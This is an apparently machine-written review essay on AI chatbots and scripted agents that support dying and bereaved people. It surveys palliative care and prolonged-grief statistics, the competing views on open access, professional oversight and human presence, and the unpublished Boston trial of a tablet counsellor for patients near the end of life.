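# AI companions for dying and bereaved people: design, safeguards and the place of professional care

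## What dying and grieving people need, and which machines they talk to

An AI listener is any artificial intelligence (AI) system that a dying or bereaved person talks to for support, whatever it was built for. Hospitals and research groups have designed some of these systems for patients, but many people use a general chatbot such as ChatGPT to talk about a diagnosis or a death. Some bereaved people talk to a chatbot that imitates the person they lost. End-of-life and bereavement care already has its own professions, services and diagnoses, but it reaches some people well and others hardly at all.

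### Care for people who are dying

Palliative care relieves the suffering of seriously ill people and their families, at any stage of the illness. According to the World Health Organization's fact sheet *Palliative care* (2020), that suffering may be physical, psychological, social or spiritual, and the people who treat it include doctors, nurses, support workers, pharmacists, physiotherapists and volunteers. Cardiovascular disease accounts for 38.5% of the adults who need palliative care and cancer for 34%, although palliative care has a reputation as cancer care. Under the longer definition in the fact sheet's European edition, palliative care aims neither to hasten nor to postpone death, and it includes helping the family through bereavement.

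Hospice is palliative care for people who will probably die within months, usually with support for the family after the death. *Hospice Care and Palliative Care* (Cobbs, Manfredi and Lynn, 2024) links hospice to terminal illness and palliative care to serious illness more broadly, so a person can have palliative care while still hoping for a cure. The distinction is partly administrative in the United States, where a doctor typically certifies that a hospice patient has six months or less to live, according to *Q&A*, a patient guide from the hospital group PeaceHealth. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, covers hospice for those who meet its criteria, and most private plans pay for at least part of palliative care, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *What to know about palliative and hospice care* (2025).

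Hospital and hospice chaplains provide spiritual care. They talk with patients and relatives of any religion or none about fear, guilt, meaning or faith, and can arrange prayer or ritual for those who want it. Chaplains work alongside nurses and social workers, and not every patient needs all three. In *How Are Academy Members Embracing This Transformative New Technology?*, Beresford reports that Arif Kamal, then president of the American Academy of Hospice and Palliative Medicine, suggested AI could help a team work out which of them a patient should see first, with a human confirming the choice.

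Most people who need this care never get it. WHO estimates that 56.8 million people a year need palliative care, including 25.7 million in their last year of life, and that about 14% of those who need it receive it. In a 2019 WHO survey of 194 member states, only 40% of countries reported that their services reached at least half of the patients who needed them.

Support after the death is even more limited. Family, friends, funeral directors and family doctors provide most of it, followed by volunteer groups, counsellors and psychologists. Palliative care services also offer some, but this can amount to little. *Bereavement support for family caregivers* reports that 95% of 236 Australian services offered some support, most often a telephone call (86%), a memorial service (66%) or a letter (55%). Only 31% ran group sessions. Across 25 European countries, more than two thirds of 370 services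 used no formal guidelines for bereavement care.

### Ordinary grief and prolonged grief disorder

Most bereaved people recover without treatment. In *Bereavement issues and prolonged grief disorder*, Hilberdink, Ghainder and colleagues (2023) describe how acute grief, with its longing, emotional pain and withdrawal, gives way to integrated grief, in which the sadness remains but no longer dominates the person's life or disables them. The acute phase usually subsides in the first few months and, according to *Prevalence and Co-Occurrence of Psychiatric Conditions Among Bereaved Adults*, resolves within a year for most people. Feelings can flare up again later, even in a normal recovery.

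A minority of bereaved people develop prolonged grief disorder, which is intense, disabling grief that persists well beyond the usual period. Both main diagnostic manuals, WHO's International Classification of Diseases (ICD-11) and the American Psychiatric Association's DSM-5-TR, include the diagnosis, but their criteria differ. The comparison below follows *Prolonged grief disorder in ICD-11 and DSM-5-TR* (Treml, Linde and colleagues, 2024), except for the time limit for children, which comes from the American Psychiatric Association's *Prolonged Grief Disorder*.

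| | ICD-11 | DSM-5-TR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time limit | Grief has lasted at least 6 months | Death at least 12 months ago (6 months for children and adolescents) |
| Core symptom | Longing for the dead person, or persistent preoccupation with them | Intense yearning, or preoccupation with thoughts or memories of the person, nearly every day for the last month |
| Further symptoms | Intense emotional pain, for example sadness, guilt, anger, denial, numbness or difficulty accepting the death; no set number | At least three of eight: identity disruption, disbelief, avoidance of reminders, intense emotional pain, difficulty returning to ordinary life, numbness, a sense that life is meaningless, intense loneliness |
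| Effect on life | Significant impairment | Significant distress or impairment |
| Social norms | Clearly exceeds what the person's culture or religion expects | Same |
| Exclusions | None listed | Another mental disorder, a substance or a medical condition does not explain the symptoms better |

The clause about norms matters because the expected length of mourning varies between cultures. Hilberdink and colleagues note that some Chinese traditions expect three years of restraint after the death of a parent or child, and that mourning rituals in Bali can continue for up to ten years. A clinician or chatbot that considers only the number of months since the death will misjudge people from such communities.

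Estimates of how common the disorder is vary widely, and much of the variation comes from how researchers find their participants. The most widely cited figures are 9.8% after mostly natural deaths and 49% after violent or unexpected ones. Hilberdink and colleagues take them from two meta-analyses, one pooling 14 studies with 8,035 people and the other 25 studies with 4,774. *Exploring public perceptions of artificial intelligence in bereavement support* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites both figures as a reason why new treatments are urgent.

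The estimates from the two meta-analyses are probably too high. Comtesse, Smid and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-national analysis of the prevalence of prolonged grief disorder*, point out that both rest on older definitions. Their own analysis applied the current criteria to 34 samples from 16 countries. The average rate was 5% in probability samples and 16% in the others, which mostly relied on volunteers. Eisma (2026), in *On estimating ICD-11 and DSM-5-TR prolonged grief disorder prevalence*, plausibly suggests that this is because people hit hard by a death are more willing to join a study about grief. The paper puts the rate in representative samples at 3 to 4%. Treml and colleagues questioned 1,062 bereaved people from a representative German sample and found rates of 4.7% under DSM-5-TR and 5.4% under ICD-11. The ICD-11 rate rose to 6.8% when they counted six months from the death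 instead of six months of symptoms.

About one in twenty is therefore a fair working figure for the rate of prolonged grief disorder among bereaved adults in general, most of whom lost someone to a natural death. The rate also falls with time. In one study of bereaved caregivers reviewed in *The prevalence of prolonged grief disorder* (Nafarieh, Krüger and colleagues, 2025), it fell from 7.3% six months after the death to 1.9% after three years.

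Violent death is harder to pin down. It does raise the risk, but three of the samples that Comtesse and colleagues list, in which unnatural deaths made up 87% or more of the losses, gave rates of 10.1%, 12.8% and 33%, and all three were non-probability samples. An earlier letter, *Prevalence rates of prolonged grief disorder are overestimated* (2025), adds that questionnaires may produce higher rates than clinical interviews would. I̶n̶ ̶s̶h̶o̶r̶t̶

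The size of the increase is still uncertain, and the 49% figure probably applies more to people who join such studies than to everyone who loses someone to violence.

In the German sample, 39 of the 1,062 respondents (3.7%) reported often or always feeling a desire to die in order to be with the dead person, which is relevant to any system that grieving people talk to.

### Three levels of need

Planners of bereavement services commonly divide need into three levels. Everyone needs company, practical help and information about what grief is like, mostly from family and friends. Some people also need organised support, such as a volunteer group or a few sessions with a counsellor. A few need specialist treatment from mental health services. Aoun, Breen and colleagues (2015) note in *Who Needs Bereavement Support?* that targeted grief interventions do little or nothing for most grievers and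 may set them back, so giving everyone specialist treatment would waste money.

Aoun and colleagues also tried to measure the levels by posting a questionnaire to clients of four Australian funeral providers 6 to 24 months after a death. They sorted the 580 people who completed its grief scale by how many of five criteria for prolonged grief they met. The low-risk group made up 58.4%, the moderate group 35.2%, and the high-risk group, who met all five criteria, 6.4%. These shares are close to the 60, 30 and 10% that the planners' model had predicted, but only 21.3% of the people contacted replied, and the groups reflect symptoms, which are an imperfect measure of the help a person needs.

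An Irish survey found a similar split, but with a larger top group. In *A public health model for bereavement care*, Weathers, Cao and colleagues (2025) screened 1,223 people who had lost someone during the COVID-19 pandemic and placed 59.7% at the lowest level, 26.1% at the middle level and 14.2% at the highest. The participants were volunteers grieving under lockdown rules, so the top figure is probably higher than it would be in ordinary times. Irish services use four levels instead of three, but the lowest level is the same. *Grief in the workplace*, a leaflet from the Irish health service (HSE), explains that people at this level need to know what to expect, and need social support and help with everyday tasks. Parents of young children who died, and people who lost someone to suicide or homicide, may be more common at the upper levels, according to the Irish Hospice Foundation's *Adult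 Bereavement Care Pyramid* (2021).

Support often doesn't reach the people who need it most. In the Australian survey, 63.9% of the high-risk group felt they had too little support, compared with 19.6% of the low-risk group. The typical low-risk respondent was about 60 and had lost a parent aged about 80. High-risk respondents were younger, and many had lost a partner or a child.

### Five kinds of AI listener

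The machines differ in who chooses the words and in what their makers intended. People write all of a scripted agent's lines in advance, and the user usually picks from set replies. A nurse or chaplain can read the whole script before any patient sees it, but the agent has no answer to anything its writers did not foresee.

The remaining kinds are mostly generative systems, in which a large language model writes a new reply each time, so nobody has checked the wording beforehand. Clinical systems built on a language model have a defined task in care, such as answering a family caregiver's questions. *Non-death loss and GenAI* (Manevich and Haber, 2026) describes such tools for relatives of people with dementia, which give tailored information, help with decisions and track burnout. Much of the AI in palliative care is software that patients never talk to. Beresford reports that software at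 the Mayo Clinic identifies hospital patients who might benefit from palliative care and drafts consultation notes. It has been weaker at recording what patients say about their values.

General-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, will discuss grief or dying as readily as everyday topics. Companion apps, such as Replika and Character.AI, offer AI companions, usually fictional characters, that keep up a relationship with the user over many conversations.

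A simulation of the dead, also called a griefbot, deadbot or generative ghost, imitates a particular dead person. Early examples could only repeat the person's existing words. In 2016 the entrepreneur Eugenia Kuyda launched a bot that replied with suitable sentences from a dead friend's messages, according to Scientific American's *Can Digital Ghosts Help Us Heal?* (2025). Her team later gave it the ability to write new messages in his style. Manevich and Haber regard that change as ethical as well as technical, because new sentences in a dead person's voice can create a stronger sense of presence and can also misrepresent that person. Such simulations are now sold commercially, and Lu and colleagues cite a Chinese case of more than 600 orders in one year, at prices from several thousand to tens of thousands of yuan.

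These kinds of machine overlap in use. Scientific American describes people who made simulations of the dead with Replika or Character.AI, and others who told ChatGPT or Gemini to play the part. A company may therefore be running simulations of dead people without having intended to offer them.

### How a language model produces a reply

A language model is a program trained on billions of words of text to predict which word comes next. When a user sends a message, the software gives the model a text containing the company's instructions, the conversation so far and sometimes stored notes about the user. The model calculates a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. The software picks one of the more likely ones, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. Companies train their models further, partly on people's ratings of the answers, which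 makes the replies more helpful and often more agreeable.

That loop favours wording that fits, and wording that fits can be false. Some systems now search the web or work through intermediate steps before answering, which reduces errors but doesn't eliminate them. The Scientific American reporter gave a simulation of his father a dozen or so emails and letters and a 100-word description. It produced the phrase "the Parkinson's that plagued my later years", which he recognised as the language of news stories and nothing like his father's. Mistakes are harder to notice in a medical setting. Sonal Admane, a palliative care doctor in Texas, told Beresford about tests in which early chatbots defined end-of-life terms. The answers seemed accurate until six physicians checked them and found wrong examples, invented references and dead links to what looked like real hospice organisations.

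### Two very different users

A dying person may be exhausted, breathless, confused or unable to type. WHO estimates that 80% of patients with cancer or AIDS have moderate to severe pain at the end of their lives. An AI companion probably needs to use speech, keep exchanges short and let the person stop halfway and return the next day. A relative or nurse may have to hold the device. Confusion can come and go, so a patient who understood on Monday that the voice belonged to a machine may not understand this on Thursday. Where palliative care exists, the patient also has a care team, and the system can report concerns to a nurse who knows the patient.

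A bereaved person can often type for hours in the middle of the night, and may have no professional contact at all. If there was a palliative care team, it may have ended contact after a telephone call. In Aoun and colleagues' high-risk group, 64% of the deaths had causes other than a life-limiting illness, so many of those families probably never met such a team. Aoun and colleagues also cite evidence that people with prolonged grief disorder are less likely than others to seek professional help. Designers of AI listeners for the bereaved therefore cannot assume that anyone is waiting to take over, and the same is true for the dying in countries where palliative care reaches few patients.

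## Three views of what a machine listener may do

Nearly everyone who writes about AI listeners accepts that many dying and bereaved people have too little human company, but they disagree about what to do. Supporters of open access think a clearly labelled machine is better than nobody and should be available to anyone who wants it. Some clinicians would allow such machines only within professional care, after testing and under supervision. Other writers, many of them chaplains or religious thinkers, believe no machine can take the place of a person who keeps someone company in dying or grief. These views overlap, and several of the people discussed below argue for parts of more than one.

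### Open access

Supporters of open access argue that grieving people often need to talk when they have no one to turn to. A widow who wakes at three in the morning will not ring her counsellor, if she has one. A man on a waiting list for therapy may wait for months. Some people grieve in secret, because the relationship was secret or because the family never mentions the suicide, and they have good reasons not to confide in anyone they know. Mourners who used chatbots have given interviewers similar reasons for doing so. A chatbot is available to all these people immediately, for little or no money. Even if it is not as good as a friend or a counsellor, supporters need only show that it is better than what the person would otherwise have, which may be nothing.

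The same reasoning applies to dying people who live far from any palliative care service. Four doctors at the All India Institute of Medical Sciences make this case in *Chatbots in Palliative Care* (2024), a BMJ blog post. They stress that patients and the relatives who look after them could get information at any hour, even in the remotest region, if they had an internet connection, and that this might make the relatives less lonely. They also cite research in which chatbots gave more empathetic replies than doctors to medical questions on social media, and infer that chatbots could provide emotional support. This inference is weak, because giving a warm answer to a stranger's medical question is very different from having a conversation with somebody who is dying.

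The largest set of figures on bereaved people comes from *Grief in the Age of AI*, a May 2026 survey of 6,002 bereaved adults in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. The company Empathy produced it with the polling firm Censuswide. Nearly one in four AI users had turned to AI during bereavement, and 97% of those who did reported a positive effect. Of all respondents, 69% said they had lacked some of the support they needed.

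Each of these figures means less than it seems to. The 69% covers every kind of missing support, and 21% of respondents wanted more time off or flexibility from work, which no chatbot can give them. Only 20% had no one to turn to, and a quarter could not get or afford professional help such as therapy or legal services. People also used AI in bereavement for practical guidance. Only one in three of those bereaved users wanted emotional comfort from it, or about one in twelve of all AI users.

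The 97% figure needs the most careful interpretation. According to Empathy's press release, it is the share who reported at least one positive impact. Someone who got help with a letter to the bank would count the same as someone who got through a terrible night, and so would someone who also came to harm. Satisfaction also doesn't show whether AI eases grief. To find that out, researchers would have to measure grief before and after, and compare people who used a chatbot with similar people who did not. Empathy has a commercial interest in the answer, because it sells bereavement support and estate planning through insurers and employers. Its press release describes general-purpose chatbots as lacking expertise in loss and contrasts them with the company's own products.

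The survey is more informative about the limits people want. While 56% were comfortable with AI giving them information about grief and guidance on coping, only 23% were comfortable with it recreating a loved one's voice. Transparency about what is real and what is AI-generated was essential to 86%, and 71% said that AI tools for grief should involve a grief counsellor or therapist. Empathy sets similar limits for its own business in *AI built for life's hardest moments looks different. Here's how* (2026), where it promises never to simulate the dead and describes using software or human staff depending on the customer's situation. One of its AI products lets people rehearse a difficult conversation before having it with a relative, which is a much narrower task than keeping a mourner company.

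Critics of open access can accept all of this and still object that comparing a chatbot with nobody is fair only for a user who would otherwise be alone. A bereaved man who might have rung his sister one evening may talk to the chatbot instead, because it is always available and is easier to talk to, never getting upset or changing the subject. The Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* reports researchers' warnings that support which is always agreeable could weaken human ties if it replaces real relationships. For users who do have nobody, the problem is that no one will notice if a conversation goes badly. Some of these users are at serious risk, as we know from the German respondents who often or always wanted to die to be with the dead person.

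Supporters reply that taking away a chatbot does not give anyone a person to call. Surveys cited by the Association for Psychological Science also suggest that nearly a quarter of American adults have already used AI for emotional support or mental health advice. Yonatan Bergman, a co-founder of Empathy, describes mourners as people who "turn to any help they can find", and sees no rush to replace human care. The supporters' argument is a good one for people who are truly alone, but for everyone else it depends on time with a chatbot adding to time with other people, which a survey of satisfied users can't establish.

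### Only within professional care

Clinicians who want to keep AI listeners within professional care pay more attention to the task than to the user's circumstances. Luonuansuu, Christensen and Hutchinson (2024) set out the reasoning in *Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Palliative Care*, a guidance note for health professionals from the Palliative Care Network of Wisconsin. They separate "front of house" tasks, in which AI deals directly with patients, from "back of house" tasks such as drafting notes or predicting which patients will deteriorate. Direct contact generally carries more ethical risk, which they define as the chance that a system deceives someone or causes harm. They place three tasks in the highest risk group: recognising and responding to emotion, giving a patient life-altering news about prognosis, and making medical recommendations to a seriously ill person.

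An AI listener responds to emotion by definition. A patient can lead it into the other two tasks just by asking how long she has left or whether she should stop treatment.

Luonuansuu and colleagues ask for significant scrutiny of such systems and suggest that an expert panel or ethics board review them before use where possible. They also want visible labels on AI-generated content, because patients may mistake it for a human's work. They do not ask for clinical trials. The Indian doctors writing for BMJ are enthusiastic about access, but they want randomised trials to establish that chatbots are accurate and reliable before the public can use them. They also want palliative care staff to help with development. Testing before release, with clinicians involved, is the core of the professional position.

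The Wisconsin guidance dates from October 2024, and its warning that language models invent information applies less to current systems, but its ranking of tasks doesn't depend on that warning. An accurate reply can still be the wrong thing to tell a frightened person at that moment, and a system that knows only what the patient has typed has little basis for judging this. A nurse on the team knows the diagnosis, what the family has heard and what the patient has asked not to hear. She can also help address the cause of the fear. A breathless man who writes that he is scared may need a change of medication as well as comfort.

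Nwosu (2026), a research lead at the British end-of-life charity Marie Curie, writes in *The potential and pitfalls of AI in palliative care* that palliative care has much less data than other specialties. Nwosu also describes an "averaging trap": when developers mix the records of dying patients into general health data, the large number of healthier people makes severe symptoms look milder than they are. Nwosu does not measure how far this affects any current chatbot, but it is still a good reason to test AI with dying people in particular, rather than assume that a system which works well for the general public works for them.

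Doctors' organisations apply the same thinking to medicine as a whole. The American College of Physicians' *New ACP paper addresses ethical use of AI in medical practice* (2026) accepts that AI can improve the efficiency and quality of care, and insists that its use rest on clinical integrity and professionalism. Some US states have gone further and reserved therapy for licensed professionals by law.

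In *A qualitative study with patients, care-partners, clinicians, and bioethicists*, Rhee, Miller and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people about AI tools in palliative care: six patients, four relatives or other care partners, five clinicians, three bioethicists and four people who were both clinicians and bioethicists. The participants agreed that AI tools need oversight and that patients need an explanation of any new tool. They thought AI lacks human intuition and grasp of nuance but could make care more efficient and consistent and extend it to more people. They valued the relationship between doctor and patient above the AI's performance. Rhee and colleagues recommend oversight committees, education for patients and a rule that patients' data be used only for their clinical care.

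The study is small, and only ten of its participants were patients or care partners, all from one hospital clinic. The researchers chose the clinicians and ethicists for their knowledge of and interest in AI, so this group may be unusually well informed and perhaps more favourable than their peers. The interviews also covered AI tools in general, and people may feel differently about a program that reads scans than about one that asks whether they are afraid. *Exploring Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on AI in Palliative Care* is even smaller, drawing on interviews with six doctors, occupational therapists and nurses. One of its three themes was that AI might enhance human care and connection, which suggests that these professionals did not see the technology only as a rival.

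Professionals are much less settled about bereaved children, and their answers depend heavily on the question. Yockel, Sleiman and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Professionals’ Views on Artificial Intelligence as an Aide for Children*, surveyed 294 people in the United States who said they worked in children's mental health and had experience with families facing a parent's death or long illness. Most of the questions about AI concerned simulations of a dead parent. In general terms, 93.2% agreed that talking to an AI-generated likeness could help a grieving child, as long as the parent had given permission and helped to put the material together before dying. When the survey turned to children losing a parent to cancer, 49% answered that the technology should not be available. (The abstract presents these 49% as supporters, but the results and discussion show that they were opponents.)

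The other 51% would all introduce the technology while the parent was still alive: 19.4% of the sample at diagnosis, 19.0% during treatment and 12.6% in hospice care. Nobody would wait until after the death, but the question was about when to start, so this does not mean that they would take the simulation away once the parent had died. The answers fit the professional position, because at those stages the parent can still consent and the care team is still present. Respondents could choose more than one party to control the tool, and 62.6% chose surviving caregivers, 59.2% health professionals and only 11.2% private companies, which sell such simulations today.

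Yockel and colleagues suggest that people judge a new technology more strictly once they have a specific case in front of them. This is plausible and is a reason to distrust the 93.2%. The sample is also doubtful. Two thirds of the original respondents came through an online post that was up for about 48 hours and offered $10 for taking part, and the researchers had limited means of checking that respondents were professionals. Even after they removed 63 unreliable or duplicate responses, the survey can show only roughly how divided such professionals are. Yockel and colleagues advise professionals to stay with traditional methods for these children until more is known.

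The main problem with restricting AI listeners to professional care is that most people who need one, both dying and bereaved, are outside it. Even within medicine, doctors rarely hold serious illness conversations (structured talks about what matters to the patient), and they hold them late. If AI listeners require professional supervision, they will mostly reach people who already have professional care. Everyone else can still use ChatGPT, which no palliative care team has tested or controls.

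Patients have also had little influence on what the professionals build. The review *Exploring the application of Artificial Intelligence in palliative care* (2026) covered fifteen studies, only one of which used a qualitative method. Patients and their caregivers supplied voice recordings and body measurements, but had no clearly documented part in designing the tools or interpreting the results. The review concludes that most of these tools put clinicians' workflow first. A supporter of open access could fairly question whether the same institutions should decide which AI companions a dying person may talk to.

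Defenders of professional control can answer that a shortage of treatment does not justify offering an untested one. They can add that one nurse could supervise many patients' use of a chatbot, stepping in when it flags a concern, which would extend the reach of a small team. This answer works for products that hospitals and hospices choose to offer. It works much less well for general-purpose chatbots, where the realistic choice is between improving how they respond to grief and leaving them as they are.

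### Human presence

Those who say that human presence cannot be delegated think a dying or grieving person needs somebody to give up time for them, be affected by what they say and remain responsible afterwards. If they are right, improving a model's replies or having a clinician check them brings the model no closer to meeting that need.

*Antiqua et nova* (2025), a Vatican doctrinal note on AI, makes a religious version of the argument. It supports AI that helps with diagnosis, eases contact between patients and staff, or brings good care to isolated people. It objects to using AI to replace patients' relationships with staff, "leaving patients to interact with a machine rather than a human being", because this "would risk worsening the loneliness that often accompanies illness". Researchers could test that prediction, but the note offers no data for it. The note also holds that a human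 being must remain responsible for treatment decisions, a moral claim that would stand even if patients turned out to be less lonely with a machine.

Nwosu, writing from within palliative medicine, similarly concludes that AI cannot replace human contact and empathy at the end of life, and that staff who rely on it too much may lose the skills such contact requires. But Nwosu sees this as a reason to use AI for paperwork, so that doctors and nurses have more time with patients.

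Chaplains, who offer presence for a living, give the most detailed account of what it might consist of. For *Chaplains' Reflections on the Design and Usage of AI for Conversational Care*, Wester, Cox and colleagues (2026) asked 18 university chaplains in Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden to build four chatbots each. The chaplains used GPT Builder, a web page where anyone can make a customised version of ChatGPT by describing what it should do. They first made a chatbot for any student they might meet, then one for each of three fictional students: Maya, whose identity was changing, Leo, who was grieving, and Samira, who wanted support in her faith. One chaplain told the builder that the chatbot should ask Leo whom he had lost, and explain what grief does to body and mind so that he would understand why he couldn't keep up with his classes. The chaplain then played the student and typed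 that he felt too sad to concentrate.

The researchers interviewed the chaplains before and after the building stage, for about an hour each time. They sorted 82 excerpts from the transcripts into four themes: listening, connecting, carrying and wanting.

For these chaplains, listening involves a lot of silence. One said that he could help someone heal just by being there silently. The chatbots answered every message immediately, and another chaplain found this pace wrong because she would have spent far more of the time listening. The theme of connecting covers what people communicate without words, through faces, tone of voice, pauses and the arrangement of the room. One chaplain wears a pride ribbon so that students can see they are welcome before anyone speaks. A colleague recalled that it meant a lot to students during the pandemic that they could still meet her in person.

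The researchers use "carrying" to mean that a chaplain takes in a person's worries and accepts some responsibility for them. One chaplain said he could read a chatbot's advice on finding meaning aloud to a student and it would be correct. He thought the student would still be disappointed, because the advice could have come from a self-help book, whereas advice from someone who has struggled with the same thing is "a meeting between two lives". Another complained that a chatbot can give any kind of information without taking responsibility for it.

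The last theme, wanting, concerns having an agenda. Several chaplains try not to have one in a conversation, and they felt that the chatbots did. The chatbots kept asking for more information and wrote far more than anyone had asked for. One chaplain said that a student who mentions a mother's recent death gets 300 words back. Another said that the chatbot seemed to want to be liked, though she added that she couldn't really use that word.

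Most of the chaplains concentrated on these shortcomings, but a minority were cautiously optimistic. One thought that AI could ask questions and make small talk perfectly well. Another said that some young people who came to her had already talked to the AI in Snapchat, and that it seemed to have helped some of them, although they still wanted to see her. Her account is mildly encouraging about the worry that chatbots keep people away from human help, but she would not have known about young people who used the chatbot and never came to her.

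The study is better evidence about chaplains' work than about dying or bereaved people. None of the participants worked as hospice chaplains, and nobody asked students what they thought. The chaplains spent about five minutes on each chatbot and had little experience with the technology, so they were judging quick first attempts. Chaplains also have a professional interest in concluding that their work is hard to replace. There is little other research to compare the study with. In *Artificial Intelligence in Spiritual Care*, Winiger, Smith and colleagues (2026) describe data on spiritual care professionals' views of AI as scarce.

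The complaints also differ in how well they support the argument that presence cannot be delegated. A developer can make replies shorter and slower and stop the questions, and a voice system can leave pauses. Wester and colleagues concede that instructions might fix some of the problems under "wanting". But instructions cannot make a chatbot physically present or give it the experience of losing its own mother. The argument therefore rests mainly on "connecting" and "carrying", and it should not rely on the fact that the chatbots of one particular year talked too much.

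Some people do feel accompanied by a machine, which is a difficulty for this position. The multi-faith organisation AI and Faith discusses an essay in which Danielle Hansen describes turning to AI while she was physically vulnerable and had spiritual questions. She experienced the conversations as something like spiritual care. Wester and colleagues also acknowledge research in which people found AI more compassionate than humans. If a patient feels heard, it is not obvious that a chaplain who has never met her is entitled to call the feeling mistaken. Human company also costs money, and a hospital can endorse the principle that only humans should keep the dying company while employing one chaplain for several hundred beds.

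A defender of presence would answer that feeling accompanied differs from being accompanied, and that the difference matters when something goes wrong. If Hansen had stopped replying, a chaplain, unlike the chatbot, would have wondered why and could have gone to look. This answer is strong where a human would otherwise be there, and most convincing as a claim about what hospitals and families owe the dying. It gives no reason to stop a lonely person from using a chatbot at night when nobody else is available.

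*Artificial Intelligence Vocabulary for Chaplains* (2026), a glossary from the Association of Professional Chaplains in the United States, notes that some health systems are introducing chatbots for patient check-ins, mental health screening and help with finding services. It warns members that they may have to evaluate whether these tools are spiritually and emotionally appropriate.

### Five questions that divide the views

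No study will show whether society owes a dying person human company, but much of the disagreement is over five factual questions.

The case for open access depends on an AI listener doing some good for people who would otherwise be alone, and little enough harm to other users. Supporters of professional control also want benefits measured in dying and bereaved people themselves, since what works for stressed students may not work for someone with weeks to live. Those who insist on human presence can accept that a chatbot gives comfort, but they would expect the comfort to be shallow or short-lived.

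The case for letting people use a chatbot without supervision is much stronger if the chatbot reliably sticks to keeping them company, even in long conversations, and doesn't start estimating how long someone has left, advising on morphine or speaking as a dead husband.

Open access relies heavily on disclosure, which means telling users, at the start or repeatedly, that they are talking to a machine. Disclosure may not be enough to protect people, though. One of the chaplains in the study by Wester and colleagues knew she was typing to a machine but said she sometimes forgot, and she thought this might be a good thing.

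Escalation means recognising that a user needs a human and bringing one in. For a hospice's own chatbot, the main difficulty is noticing the need. A general chatbot, even if it notices every warning sign, may be able to do little more than give a phone number.

Substitution happens when people seek or offer less human care because a machine is in use. A widow might stop ringing her friends, or a hospital might cut its chaplains' hours because patients now have an app. If neither happens much, the Vatican has much less reason for its main fear about patients. If both are common, it is wrong to compare a chatbot with having nobody, because some of the people now alone with one would otherwise have had human company.

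## What studies with seriously ill people have found

Most of the direct evidence on AI systems that talk with seriously ill people comes from two projects in Boston. In one, patients kept a tablet with a scripted counsellor at home for six months. In the other, patients in an emergency department talked for about five minutes with a generative system called ED GOAL-AI. Both teams hoped that a machine could start conversations that doctors tend to start late or never.

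*Exploring the Feasibility and Acceptability of AI-Mediated Serious Illness Conversations* (Rahman, Cheriyan and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 37% of older people with a serious illness say a doctor has held a serious illness conversation with them, and that these conversations happen on average 33 days before death. The figures come from studies published in 2008 and 2012, so practice may have improved since. Patients who have these conversations tend to receive less unwanted aggressive treatment, although people willing to talk about dying may be more inclined to refuse such treatment anyway.

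### A scripted counsellor on a tablet

The Boston counsellor is an animated character that speaks, nods and gestures. It greets the patient by name, makes small talk and offers a choice of topics. The patient replies by touching one of several answers on the screen. Timothy Bickmore, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, developed it with Boston Medical Center for people in roughly their last year of life. In Northeastern Global News' *Professor designs chatbot to help, comfort patients*, he described patients using it several times a day.

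Michael Paasche-Orlow, a doctor who worked with Bickmore on the project, lists six modules in his webinar *Conversational Agents to Improve Quality of Life in Palliative Care*: symptoms, exercise, meditation, spiritual needs, advance care planning and storytelling. The exercises differ for patients who can walk and those confined to a chair or bed. Advance care planning means deciding ahead of time what treatment one would want. The counsellor explains how to choose someone to make decisions if the patient no longer can, what may happen if the patient's heart stops, and how to fill in a do-not-resuscitate form. It does not produce the documents, but Smithsonian Magazine reports that relatives can see when the patient is ready to discuss them. The stories and small talk are meant to keep the patient company, so the counsellor is an AI companion as well as a health tool.

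People wrote every line of the chatbot's dialogue. The team met weekly for more than a year, and clinicians and some hospital chaplains helped Bickmore's students and staff map out the dialogue. Bickmore told The Huntington News, for *End-of-life chatbot aims to comfort terminally ill patients*, that the software combines the lines differently depending on the time of day, the patient's needs and spiritual background, and how far the illness has progressed.

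Limiting patients to set replies was a safety measure. Bickmore worried that patients treat such a system as a "health oracle". A patient who could type or say anything might ask about a condition that nobody had planned for and receive harmful advice. He added that no software of the time could fully understand unrestricted language. This second reason has largely gone, since current language models can handle almost any phrasing. By 2024 Bickmore's laboratory was testing agents built on them for alcohol counselling. The first reason still holds, because a system can understand a question and still give harmful advice.

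A nurse monitors the system's alerts and decides whether the patient needs a palliative care specialist. One of the project's main purposes was to get people into palliative care sooner. Bickmore's impression was that a third of patients referred to hospice die within a week, and he wanted to reach them up to a year before death.

### What is known about its effects

The first published test involved older adults who were not selected for being ill. In *Talk About Death*, Utami, Bickmore and colleagues (2017) had them discuss end-of-life topics with the animated character. According to The Ladders, the 44 participants were all aged 55 or over, and the topics included wills, funerals and choosing someone to make medical decisions. All were comfortable with the conversation. They felt less anxious afterwards, both in general and about death, and more of them intended to make a will.

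This was encouraging, because a machine that raises the subject of death could easily have frightened people. But anxiety can also fall simply because an awkward conversation is over, and people who intend to make a will may not make one. A healthy 60-year-old who finds it interesting to plan a funeral with an animated character is also in a very different position from someone who expects to die this year.

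The researchers then ran a much larger trial with patients (NCT02750865), comparing usual care with usual care plus the counsellor. According to the grant summary on Grantome, the researchers planned to enrol 182 patients in each group, each with a caregiver. The first participant joined in August 2017. PlainTrial's copy of the registry entry, *Conversational Agents to Improve Quality of Life in Palliative Care*, lists a total of 367 participants and an end date of October 2022.

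The main outcome was quality of life, which the researchers measured by telephone every month for six months, using a 15-item palliative care questionnaire. They predicted that patients with the counsellor would have a better quality of life, receive palliative care more often, use hospitals less and cost less to look after. They also randomly divided the counsellor group between a version that covered only medication, exercise, symptoms and stress and one that also covered spiritual needs and advance care planning. That comparison could show whether patients benefit when a machine raises the subjects of faith and death as well as giving practical help.

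No results appear to be public. PlainTrial's copy from August 2026, nearly four years after the trial ended, contains none. Bickmore's *Curriculum Vitae* (2024), complete to the end of November that year, lists a 2018 conference abstract on the trial's design and a 2024 paper based on interviews, but no paper on the trial's outcomes.

The missing results matter because this is by far the largest known randomised test of an AI companion with people near the end of life. If patients with the counsellor did better, hospices have a reason to offer something similar but don't know it. If they did no better, developers are repeating an idea that has already failed once, using money and patients that could go to something else. Researchers and journals are generally slower to publish disappointing results, but a trial that ran through the COVID-19 pandemic could have stalled for many other reasons.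 The lack of published results therefore doesn't show that the counsellor failed, and the 44 volunteers don't prove that it worked. The patients also gave some of the last months of their lives to the study, which is a strong reason to publish whatever it found.

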